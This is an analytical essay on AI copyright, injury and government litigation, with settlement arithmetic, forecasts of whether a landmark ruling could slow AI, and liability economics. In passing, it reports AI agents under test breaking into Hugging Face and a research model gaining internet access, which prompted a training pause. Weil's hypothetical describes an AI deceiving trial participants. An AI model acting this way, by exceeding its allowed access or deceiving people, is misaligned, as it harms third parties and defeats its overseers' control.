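The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than seven million (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered the copyright in time. Copyright law sets the range of damages for each work, so multiplying that range by the number of works gives the range for the total.

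| Damages per work | Total for 482,460 works | Share of the $13 billion Anthropic raised in September 2025 | Share of the $131 billion it held in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for an innocent mistake | $96 million | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million | 3% | 0.3% |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion | 12% | 1% |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion | 111% | 11% |
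| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion | 557% | 55% |

Alsup described $750 as the most common award in copyright cases, so Anthropic paid about four times the most likely amount. Fear of an unlikely but enormous award can explain why. Suppose the jury would have awarded either $750 or $150,000 for every work, with probability q of the higher figure. Expected damages would then be 362 + 72,007q million dollars, which equals the $1.5 billion settlement when q is 1.6%. A company that saw a 2% chance of the maximum would have been right to settle for that amount, even before counting legal fees or the danger of bankruptcy.

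The writers also had reasons to accept the settlement. They could have lost at trial or on appeal, and the Ninth Circuit might have broken up the class. Courts have also suggested that multiplying statutory damages across a very large class could violate the constitutional right to due process, so a judge might have cut a $72 billion award. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025) reported Alsup's remark that Anthropic could have bought some of the books for as little as $1 each. Compared with that price, $3,000 per book is a heavy penalty.

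Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in September 2025. He has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026. It is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Copyright owners had claimed 91% of the works by April 2026.

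Some authors wanted the judge to make Anthropic delete its models. She replied that this went beyond the settlement, which requires the company to destroy only the pirated files. Anthropic said it had not trained any commercially released model on those files. If so, the settlement gave it no reason to retrain those models.

The settlement covers only past copying, so book copyright owners can still sue Anthropic over what Claude writes or over later training. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and some have brought their own suits. Even at $150,000 each, those works would cost Anthropic about $270 million.

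### The settlement beside Anthropic's funding

Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. It had earlier expected to raise about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. The settlement is about 1% of the money raised by October and less than 2% of the money raised in the offering.

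These comparisons make Anthropic's position in 2025 look stronger than it was. When it settled, Anthropic reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion, so $1.5 billion was nearly four months' sales. By May 2026 annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026), making the settlement equal to about 12 days' sales. Anthropic is also paying in instalments. It had paid two of $300 million and one of $450 million by late August 2026, and owes the last $450 million by September 2027, according to the schedule in AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* and the payment record in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

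Investment in Anthropic hardly paused. On September 2, 2025, a week after the two sides told the court they had a deal, the company announced a $13 billion round that valued it at $183 billion. A $65 billion round in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*.

This only partly proves the trade groups wrong, because they were warning about a trial that never happened. A verdict in December 2025 at the ordinary maximum of $30,000 per work would have cost Anthropic more than it raised in its September funding round. Its investors might have put in more money to save it, or waited for the appeal. The same verdict would have been far less dangerous by October 2026, when the company could have paid even $72 billion from its own funds, though it would have had to cut its spending on data centres.

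Even a verdict that put Anthropic out of business would have ruined the industry only if Anthropic's rivals faced similar piracy claims and could not pay. Meta had also downloaded pirated books, but it could pay far more than Anthropic. The larger companies would probably have gained Anthropic's customers and researchers.

### Songs and newspapers

A German court has gone further than any American one in holding a chatbot developer liable. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced almost word for word in reply to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by showing users the lyrics and by storing them in the model.

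The ruling on storage could affect far more than the nine songs. A developer can block a chatbot from printing certain lyrics with an inexpensive filter. But if the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, contain an unlawful copy, removing that copy may require retraining. A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that an image model that does not store the pictures it was trained on is not an infringing copy of them.

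The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs and to pay damages. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and said it concerned a limited set of lyrics and did not affect the millions of people in Germany who use its products. ChatGPT stayed available there. A trial court's judgment on so few songs is weak evidence of what would happen if higher courts applied its reasoning to all memorised text.

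American music publishers have filed two suits against Anthropic, the first in 2023 over song lyrics. In the second, filed in January 2026, Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO seek more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide. That assumes the maximum of $150,000 for each song. At the rate Anthropic paid for books, the total would be about $60 million, roughly one-fiftieth as much, so the headline figure is a poor guide to what the company will eventually pay.

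The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its case is now grouped with similar ones in a federal court in Manhattan, which had not ruled on fair use when the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in September 2026. In May 2025, a judge in the litigation ordered OpenAI to keep chat records that it would normally have deleted, and the order lasted until that September. It raised privacy concerns and increased storage costs, but OpenAI kept training and selling its models.

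### Injury suits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a chatbot service run by Character Technologies, lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. In May 2025 a judge let most of Garcia's case continue. The company later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families before any jury reached a verdict.

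Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation. The sale still needed the court's approval. Character.AI said that the service would keep running but that the company would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the new owner.

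The lawsuits probably contributed to Character.AI's decline. They brought legal bills and bad publicity, and led to a ban that lost the company many young users. But the company had already weakened considerably before the first suit over a death. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with some of their researchers. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology, and much of the money went to Character.AI's shareholders. Character.AI then stopped building its own large models. It also had to compete with free general-purpose chatbots that can play characters.

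By the tally's standard, the effect on the company is therefore disputed. The effect on the product is clearer, since teenagers lost a service they had been using. That change came before any court had found the company liable. OpenAI also introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his suicide. Public pressure and questions from regulators also pushed both companies toward these changes, so the lawsuits don't fully explain them.

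### Government cases

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Unlike the copyright cases, the suit concerns how a developer tests its most advanced systems. A court order in such a case could directly restrict the development of new models, but this one was less than three weeks old in early December.

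Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The label keeps Anthropic out of defence work. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on separate procurement laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the separate designation it reviewed.

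The D.C. Circuit's decision is a legal loss for Anthropic, which wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon, but the government imposed the restriction and the judges only declined to remove it. Within about three months of the designation, Anthropic reported the $47 billion revenue figure and raised $65 billion at the $965 billion valuation. Defence contracts were a small part of its business, and a California judge had already blocked some of the government's measures in March, so the designation was less of a threat to its investors than it appeared.

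### Chips and capabilities since the first loss

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The data run to mid-2026, so they cover the first *Ross* ruling, Alsup's ruling and the settlement that followed, and the Munich decision. Epoch could describe growth over the whole period with a single rate.

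Growth slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold, but the change came too early for the courts to have caused it. The slower rate began in 2024, and Bibas first rejected fair use in *Ross* in February 2025.

AI capabilities have also kept rising. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, had been growing by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

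Progress was especially fast at Anthropic, which had paid the largest settlement. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that ended just after Alsup approved the settlement. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. If paying for pirated books slowed Anthropic at all, much stronger factors outweighed the effect.

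### What a before-and-after comparison can detect

In a boom, sales rise after almost any event, so comparing sales before and after a ruling can miss a loss it caused. Suppose a ruling permanently cut chip sales by a tenth, enough to count as an industry shift. With sales otherwise growing 2.5-fold a year, they would still be 2.25 times as high a year after the ruling as before it.

It is better to compare sales with the earlier trend, as the test for an industry shift requires. If sales double every nine months, a delay of d months leaves them below trend by

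1 − 2^(−d/9)

A one-month delay leaves a gap of 7%, and a three-month delay one of 21%. The gap reaches a tenth after about six weeks.

But the trend is uncertain. If the true doubling time without the ruling was ten months and an analyst assumed nine, sales would appear to be 9% below trend after a year even if the ruling had no effect. An error in the other direction could hide a real loss of the same size. Epoch has only about six quarters of data on growth at this rate from before the Munich ruling, so an analyst could easily be off by a month.

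If the losses of 2025 had delayed worldwide chip sales by three months or more, a gap of about a fifth should have opened by mid-2026, and there is no sign of one in Epoch's series. A delay of a few weeks could have gone unnoticed. Chips were also scarce, so other buyers would have taken any that a developer gave up because of the court losses.

The capabilities index is less sensitive to delays. The best score rises 14 points a year, so a three-month delay lowers it by 3.5 points. A single strong model can hide that, as Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points in one release. A release postponed for reasons unrelated to a lawsuit can also look like a delay caused by one. For example, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developer intends.

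### The pause that no court ordered

The clearest recent halt to frontier AI training came from a developer, OpenAI, which paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the pause and reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in only some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

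No court appears to have stopped a leading developer's training run. The judge in the music publishers' first case refused even a narrow injunction, and Judge Chesney's order against Perplexity concerned a shopping assistant and never took effect. The Munich order covers nine songs. The 2025 order required OpenAI to preserve records, and the *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy files that it says it had not used in its commercial models. Ross stopped work, but it was never a leading developer.

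OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days. If it had delayed the whole industry's computing power by 11 days, the gap in Epoch's chip series would have been less than 3%, and the capabilities index would have been less than half a point lower. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's record, according to Epoch AI. A court order that stopped training for 11 days would be just as hard to find in these figures.

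## How likely is a single future ruling to slow AI?

The court losses of 2025 and 2026 had no visible effect on AI spending or progress, but judges have not yet decided the cases with the most at stake. The tally of earlier landmark losses suggests a starting estimate for those cases of about a 14% chance that a landmark loss shifts its industry, with a plausible range of 5% to 32%. Some of the differences between AI and music downloads, asbestos and instant cameras lower this estimate, and others raise it.

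### Why a loss might do less damage in AI

The leading AI developers can afford to lose a court case. The companies in the tally that rulings clearly brought down were all young, whereas Anthropic held $131 billion in October 2026. The leading developers also have close competitors, so if a court stopped one company, many of its customers could move to another.

Implant makers waited eight years for help from Congress, but AI companies had the government's support before the most important ruling. Insurance Journal reports that the Justice Department's September 2026 filing in support of OpenAI appears to be the first time the US government has taken a side in the AI training suits. The filing, which appears in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), also says that President Trump has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing. Collective licensing would let developers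 buy the rights to many works at once, which could make a court loss less damaging.

The department's support covered only the training stage. It took no position on whether mass licensing is feasible, or whether it would pose "an existential threat to the American AI industry". It claimed only that paid licences would hamper innovation and put American companies behind competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the filing surprised key agencies, so other parts of the government may be less committed.

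If a court stopped American companies, competitors abroad would maintain some of the worldwide pace of AI development and would give Congress and the White House a reason to act quickly.

Lawsuits also move slowly compared with model development. *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, February 2026) listed the next cases likely to produce fair use rulings and noted that most, if not all, had already extended their schedules at least once. Judge Eumi Lee was due to hear arguments in the music publishers' case on July 15 and was still questioning the two sides on October 30. An order about a model that had already been replaced would do the developer little harm, but a rule against the way the company trains its models would apply to the replacement too.

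### Why a loss might do more damage

Most leading AI developers have trained on copyrighted work without permission, whereas Kodak's rivals in photography did not depend on Polaroid's patents. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) lists 138 suits as of August 29, up from about 80 the site reported in February. A single ruling that rejected fair use for training would strengthen nearly all of these suits.

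A few companies also account for most AI spending. If a company with a third of the total cut its spending by 30% and nobody made up the difference, the total would fall by 10%.

Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on investors' confidence to pay for computing, according to City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, whereas cigarette companies could pay the states out of steady profits. Tamlin Bason, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told City AM that unresolved copyright suits were a central risk for AI share offerings because their possible cost is so hard to estimate.

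Anthropic's share offering tested that worry. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports the prospectus's warning that courts had not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to AI training. Investors still bought the shares the next month. But Bason considered Anthropic much less exposed than OpenAI, which has no ruling in its favour on training, so the sale is weak evidence of how investors would treat OpenAI after a loss.

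Statutory damages grow with the number of works. News publishers in the New York case against OpenAI assert 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Damages would be $8.1 billion at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, about $33 billion at the rate Anthropic paid for books, and $1.62 trillion at the $150,000 maximum.

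A company that lost would probably pay far less than the maximum. Anthropic's settlement covered far fewer works than the company had downloaded, and Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially "Business-Ending" Copyright Lawsuit* notes that judges routinely cut enormous awards. But a large award can hurt a company before any judge cuts it, because an appeal bond usually requires collateral worth the whole award and an annual fee of 1–2% of the award. OpenAI could manage the annual fee of $81 million to $162 million on an $8.1 billion award, but no company could find collateral for a $1.62 trillion award.

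Given these differences, an AI loss that only costs money is less likely to slow AI than the average loss in the tally, unless the statutory damages are extremely high. A loss that forbids training on unlicensed work is more likely than average to slow it, because it would apply to several companies at once.

### What forecasters have predicted

Most published forecasts concern the New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit* (2023) combined the forecasts of 35 people. Manifold's *New York Times vs. OpenAI* (2023) is a play-money market, and Kalshi's *New York Times wins OpenAI lawsuit?* is a real-money market with about $29,000 in trades.

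| Forecast | Date | Times wins | OpenAI wins | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Early 2025 | 34% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Manifold | July 2025 | 25% | 20% | 32% |
| Metaculus | Before 2026 | 15% | 27% | 53% |

Kalshi's figure is the highest partly because its rules count a win on any of the newspaper's claims, including minor ones. Each of the three figures is old, comes from a thinly traded market or is based on few forecasters. The case had no outcome by January 1, 2026, when Metaculus had planned to resolve its question, so its forecasters seem to have expected the courts to move faster.

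Individual opinions varied more widely. After Judge Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, the investor Jason Calacanis put the chance that OpenAI would lose to the Times at 5% or 10%. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *What are the odds the Supreme Court finds AI training is fair* (2025) called that figure inexplicably low and put the odds against fair use at 50% or more. A year later, after judges had ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training, Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) described a developing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours fair use. The law firm did not expect final answers in 2026.

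Forecasts about remedies bear more directly on whether a ruling could slow AI. Good Judgment Open's *In NY Times v. Microsoft/OpenAI, will a federal court issue any injunctive* asked whether the Times would get an injunction over training by March 1, 2025. The 53 forecasters put the chance at 7%, and the Times got no injunction. A 2025 version of the question extended the deadline to the end of that year. The crowd's forecast was 20% at one point, and again the Times got no such order.

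Forecasters also thought large payouts were unlikely. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2023) gave a 10% chance that a US court would order a payment of at least $100 million over AI training data before 2026, and the forecast later fell to 4%. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in August 2025, but in a settlement, which may not count as a court order. In Metaculus (2025), forecasters gave a 33% chance that Disney and Universal's suit against the image generator Midjourney would settle by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance that the studios would win at least $50 million by then.

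None of these questions asks what a loss would do to AI investment or to the pace of progress.

### A forecast in four steps

One way to fill that gap is to split a slowdown into the events it would require and estimate each one. For a court to slow AI by restricting it, four things would have to happen:

1. A leading developer loses a landmark case by the end of 2028, and the loss is final, meaning that no appeal can still undo it.
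2. The remedy restricts training or the release of models, instead of only costing money.
3. No stay, settlement, licence or statute lifts the restriction within six months.
4. The restriction spreads to other leading developers.

Settlements do not count as final losses in this forecast. If they did, Anthropic's settlement would already have made the first event certain. They are treated instead as a way to escape a restriction.

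A 35% chance of a final loss is higher than some forecasts for the Times case alone because several developers face several suits. Three independent cases with a 13% chance each would give about 34%. The actual cases raise similar legal questions, so their outcomes are correlated, which lowers the combined chance. Slow litigation lowers it too. City AM reported that trials in the New York litigation could stretch into 2027, and an appeal typically takes most of another year before anyone petitions the Supreme Court.

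The chance that the remedy restricts training might be 20%. At least four of the 17 losses in the tally, or about a quarter, led a court to stop the product or practice in dispute. These were Kodak's, Napster's, Aereo's and the one over Privacy Shield. No judge has yet stopped a leading AI developer from training, and since *eBay v. MercExchange* judges have had more freedom to award money instead of issuing an injunction.

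The chance that a restriction lasts six months might be 30%, because developers would have many ways to escape it. The most obvious is to license the material. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the New York court in October 2026 that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist, and cited deals such as the Times' agreement with Amazon. The group has an interest in saying so, and deals with a few large owners do not prove that a developer could license everything it needs. Settlements are also common. By August 2026, one of the three big record companies suing the song generator Suno had settled, as had two of the three suing its competitor Uncharted Labs.

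If a restriction lasted, it would probably affect other developers too, because they train their models in similar ways. The illustration uses 70% rather than a higher figure because a court might base its decision on something only the losing company did, such as using a particular pirated library.

| Event | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss by the end of 2028 | 20% | 35% | 55% |
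| Remedy restricts training or release | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Restriction lasts six months | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Restriction spreads | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| **All four** | **0.1%** | **1.5%** | **11%** |

The product of the middle column is 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about 1.5%. These inputs are illustrative. They are reasonable given the evidence above, but another forecaster could defend quite different ones.

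### How multiplying guesses can mislead

Errors in the four guesses multiply, so if each guess is too low by a factor of 1.5, the product is too low by a factor of about five. This is why the high version is almost a hundred times the low one, although no input differs between them by more than a factor of four. The two columns are not a confidence interval, since the truth would match one of them only if all four guesses were wrong in the same direction.

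Each probability also has to assume that the earlier events have already happened. People often estimate each event on its own, which gives the wrong answer when the events share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that judges and politicians turn hostile to AI after a loss. If they do, the chances of a restriction, of its lasting and of its spreading are 35%, 50% and 90%. If they don't, the chances are 5%, 10% and 50%. The averages are 20%, 30% and 70%, the same as in the middle column, and multiplying them gives 4.2%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases' products, 15.75% and 0.25%, which is 8%, or nearly twice as much.

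The number of steps also affects the estimate, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. A forecaster could split the third event into four steps: no stay, no settlement, no licence and no statute. A 74% probability for each seems cautious, but multiplying them gives a 30% chance that none of the four happens. The true chance would be higher if one obstacle, such as owners who refuse to sell, blocked both a settlement and a licence.

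Finally, the four events cover only one way a ruling could slow AI. The forecast would have missed Napster, which closed under a preliminary injunction long before any final judgment. It also leaves out losses that slow an industry through cost or fear, as happened when the implant makers' suppliers withdrew.

### Comparing the forecast with the base rate

The 1.5% is not directly comparable to the much higher base rate of 14%. The base rate applies once a landmark loss has happened, while the 1.5% also accounts for the chance that no such loss happens before 2029. Similarly, a driver's chance of dying in a crash this year is much smaller than their chance of dying if they have a serious crash.

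If a leading developer has already lost, the first event drops out of the calculation, leaving 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about 4%. The low version gives 0.6% and the high version 20%. Since the forecast requires a final loss, the fairest comparison is with the 13 losses in the tally that no higher court undid. The middle estimate for those losses is 18%.

Much of the remaining gap comes from losses that only cost money. In several of the tally's disputed cases, including asbestos and tobacco, no court banned anything. In the middle version, 80% of final losses would only cost money. If 5% of those shifted the industry, they would add 4 percentage points and bring the total to about 8%. To reach the tally's 14%, about one in eight would have to shift the industry.

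One in eight seems too high for companies this rich, which raised more money after their losses than before. But 5% is also a guess, and it would be too low if a judge awarded close to the maximum statutory damages. About 8% per final landmark loss is a reasonable compromise. Multiplying that by the 35% chance of a loss gives about 3% by the end of 2028. If AI developers eventually lose three such cases, the chance that at least one shifts the industry would be about 22%, assuming the cases are independent.

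The 4% also measures something different from an industry shift. A six-month ban on training with unlicensed work could leave spending almost unchanged, because companies would still need chips to run their existing models for customers. But it could delay the next generation of models by months, which is the harm Ball had in mind. Restrictions therefore matter more for forecasting the pace of development, while damages and licence fees matter more for forecasting investment.

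### Rulings that should change the estimate

The next important ruling is Judge Sidney Stein's in New York. OpenAI, Microsoft and the copyright owners have asked him to decide fair use without a trial, in litigation that combines a dozen similar suits. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6, 2026. He had not ruled by November 11.

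Stein's reasons will matter as much as the result. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria suggested that training could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copied a particular book. That theory would apply to almost any chatbot, so a ruling that relied on it would extend to other cases more easily than one about ChatGPT repeating Times articles. Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard Law School objects that courts have traditionally worried about competition from substantially similar works (Jahner 2026, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*).

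Stein could also rule that training is lawful but that what the chatbot does afterwards is not. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took this view in a brief supporting neither side. It considered the training behind ChatGPT likely fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, notes that the Justice Department also distinguished training from infringing outputs. OpenAI could respond to such a loss by changing how ChatGPT answers, so this possibility should slightly lower the estimated chance that a ruling slows AI, even though headlines would call the ruling a defeat.

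An appeals court decision on training a generative model would matter more than Stein's because it would bind other judges. *Ross* is not such a decision. Before the Third Circuit ruled, Jake Linford of Florida State University told Jahner that AI companies could easily confine a win for Thomson Reuters to its own facts. The authors who lost to Meta asked in 2026 for permission to appeal early. Meta opposed the request (Weld, 2026, *Meta Fights Authors' Bid For Quick Appeal In AI Training Case*), and by July 30 there was no early appeal (Contreras, 2026). The Ninth Circuit probably can't rule on the issue until that case ends or another one is appealed.

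An order to destroy a leading model should change the estimate most, because it would show that a judge was willing to restrict development itself. Anthropic's settlement set no such precedent, because the company kept its models. If a judge did order destruction, most of the damage would depend on whether an appeals court suspended the order.

A verdict against a developer after a disaster that killed many people would cause only part of any slowdown that followed, because juries in such cases award money and the disaster itself would already have frightened investors and legislators. At the median pace of federal trials, a suit filed in January 2027 would reach a jury in about July 2029, after this forecast ends. A verdict could still make Congress less willing to lift a restriction.

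The table applies these judgments to the middle version of the forecast. The inputs are again illustrative.

| New event | Final loss | Restricts | Lasts | Spreads | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (December 2026) | 35% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 1.5% |
| Stein accepts fair use for training | 20% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 0.8% |
| Stein faults only ChatGPT's answers | 50% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 1% |
| Stein rejects fair use for training | 55% | 25% | 30% | 80% | 3% |
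| Appeals court accepts fair use for generative training | 10% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 0.4% |
| Appeals court rejects it | 60% | 25% | 30% | 90% | 4% |
| Jury verdict after a mass-casualty event | 50% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 3% |
| Judge orders a leading model destroyed | 60% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 6% |
| Appeals court refuses to suspend that order | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 12% |

A judge's remarks during a hearing deserve much less weight. On October 21, 2026, Judge Lee seemed open to the argument that Anthropic's use of song lyrics was fair, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. Anyone who revised a forecast after the first hearing would have had to reverse the change after the second.

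## What does this mean for AI governance that relies on liability?

If a final landmark loss has only about an 8% chance of shifting AI investment, people who want the courts to slow the industry are unlikely to succeed through a single case. But most people who favour suing AI companies instead want developers to take more care, victims to receive compensation, companies to hand over documents, or legislators to act.

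| Aim | What a lawsuit has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow development | Restrict or impoverish most leading developers | None of the 17 losses in the tally clearly shifted its industry |
| More care | Make developers expect to pay for harm | Medical devices launched during and after injury suits were safer |
| Compensation | End in a payment that the defendant can afford | Anthropic's $1.5 billion for book copyright owners |
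| Disclosure | Reach discovery, or end in a deal to publish documents | Tobacco companies' internal files |
| Legislation | Attract the attention of politicians | The vaccine compensation act of 1986 |

Slowing AI development is the only goal of liability that depends on one court loss changing the whole industry. Liability can also compensate victims and reveal information without that effect. A victim can collect damages from a company that keeps growing, and plaintiffs can obtain documents in discovery even if they lose at trial.

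Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the vaccine compensation programme. The share in the asbestos litigation was about 43%.

### How the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will compare the cost of a precaution with the liability the precaution would avoid. Suppose a chatbot feature has a 10% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, so a company that always had to pay for the harm would install it if it cost less than that per year.

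Companies don't always have to pay for the harm they cause, because victims may not know what hurt them or may be unable to afford a lawyer. If a company expects to pay only 40% of the time, a safeguard that prevents $10 million in harm is worth only $4 million to it. It will turn the safeguard down if it costs $6 million, even though society would benefit. Economists usually justify punitive damages as a way to close this gap. If courts multiplied each award by 2.5, the company would again expect to pay the full $10 million.

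In general, a precaution is worth this much to the company:

value to the company = q × (fall in risk) × (harm, or the company's assets if they are smaller)

Here q is the chance that the company has to pay when harm occurs. A company can learn q from a steady run of ordinary cases, so deterrence does not require a landmark ruling, although it does require that the company be able to pay.

### Harm larger than the company

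Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, summarise the economist Steven Shavell's point that such a company will disregard any liability above its assets. They write about start-ups that sell automated legal advice to thousands of people and could pay little for mistakes. The leading AI developers can pay for most ordinary harms, but not for a catastrophe.

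Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer has $1 trillion in assets. Halving the risk would save society an expected 0.0005 × $10 trillion = $5 billion a year. It would save the developer only 0.0005 × $1 trillion = $0.5 billion a year, because the developer cannot lose more than it has. The developer would therefore reject a safeguard that halved the risk for $2 billion a year, even though society should want it.

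Liability gives developers even less reason to take precautions that would make a disaster smaller. Cutting the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would be worth $8 billion a year to society but nothing to the developer, which would be bankrupt either way.

A trillion dollars is also a high estimate of what a company could lose. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, but most of that was expected future profit, which a catastrophe would wipe out. The company held $131 billion in October. If it could lose only that much, halving the risk would be worth about $66 million to it.

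AI companies also have reasons other than money to be careful. The people who run them would suffer in a catastrophe too, and OpenAI paused training in September 2026 without a court order. But other pressures encourage risk-taking. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists a race for market share and overconfident founders among them. It also notes that market forces help to discipline companies whose products hurt their own customers, but do much less to protect bystanders.

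### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

The best-known plan for using liability to reduce catastrophic AI risk comes from the law professor Gabriel Weil. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that the central problem is economic because developers create risks that other people bear. He was answering three researchers who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrived.

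Weil wants strict liability for harms from advanced AI. The law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he gives the example of a neighbour who has to pay if their pet tiger bites off your hand, even if the cage was good.

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, points out that "don't release the system" does not count. To avoid negligence, companies also only have to follow established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so Weil wants a rule that rewards developers for finding new methods.

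Strict liability does nothing about judgment-proof companies. To address this problem, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

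Current law would not allow this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation, while the ratio in his example is 200 to 1. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. At 9 to 1, the punitive damages would be $90 million, 4.5% of what his method requires. He thinks state courts could change the malice rule but considers legislation more likely.

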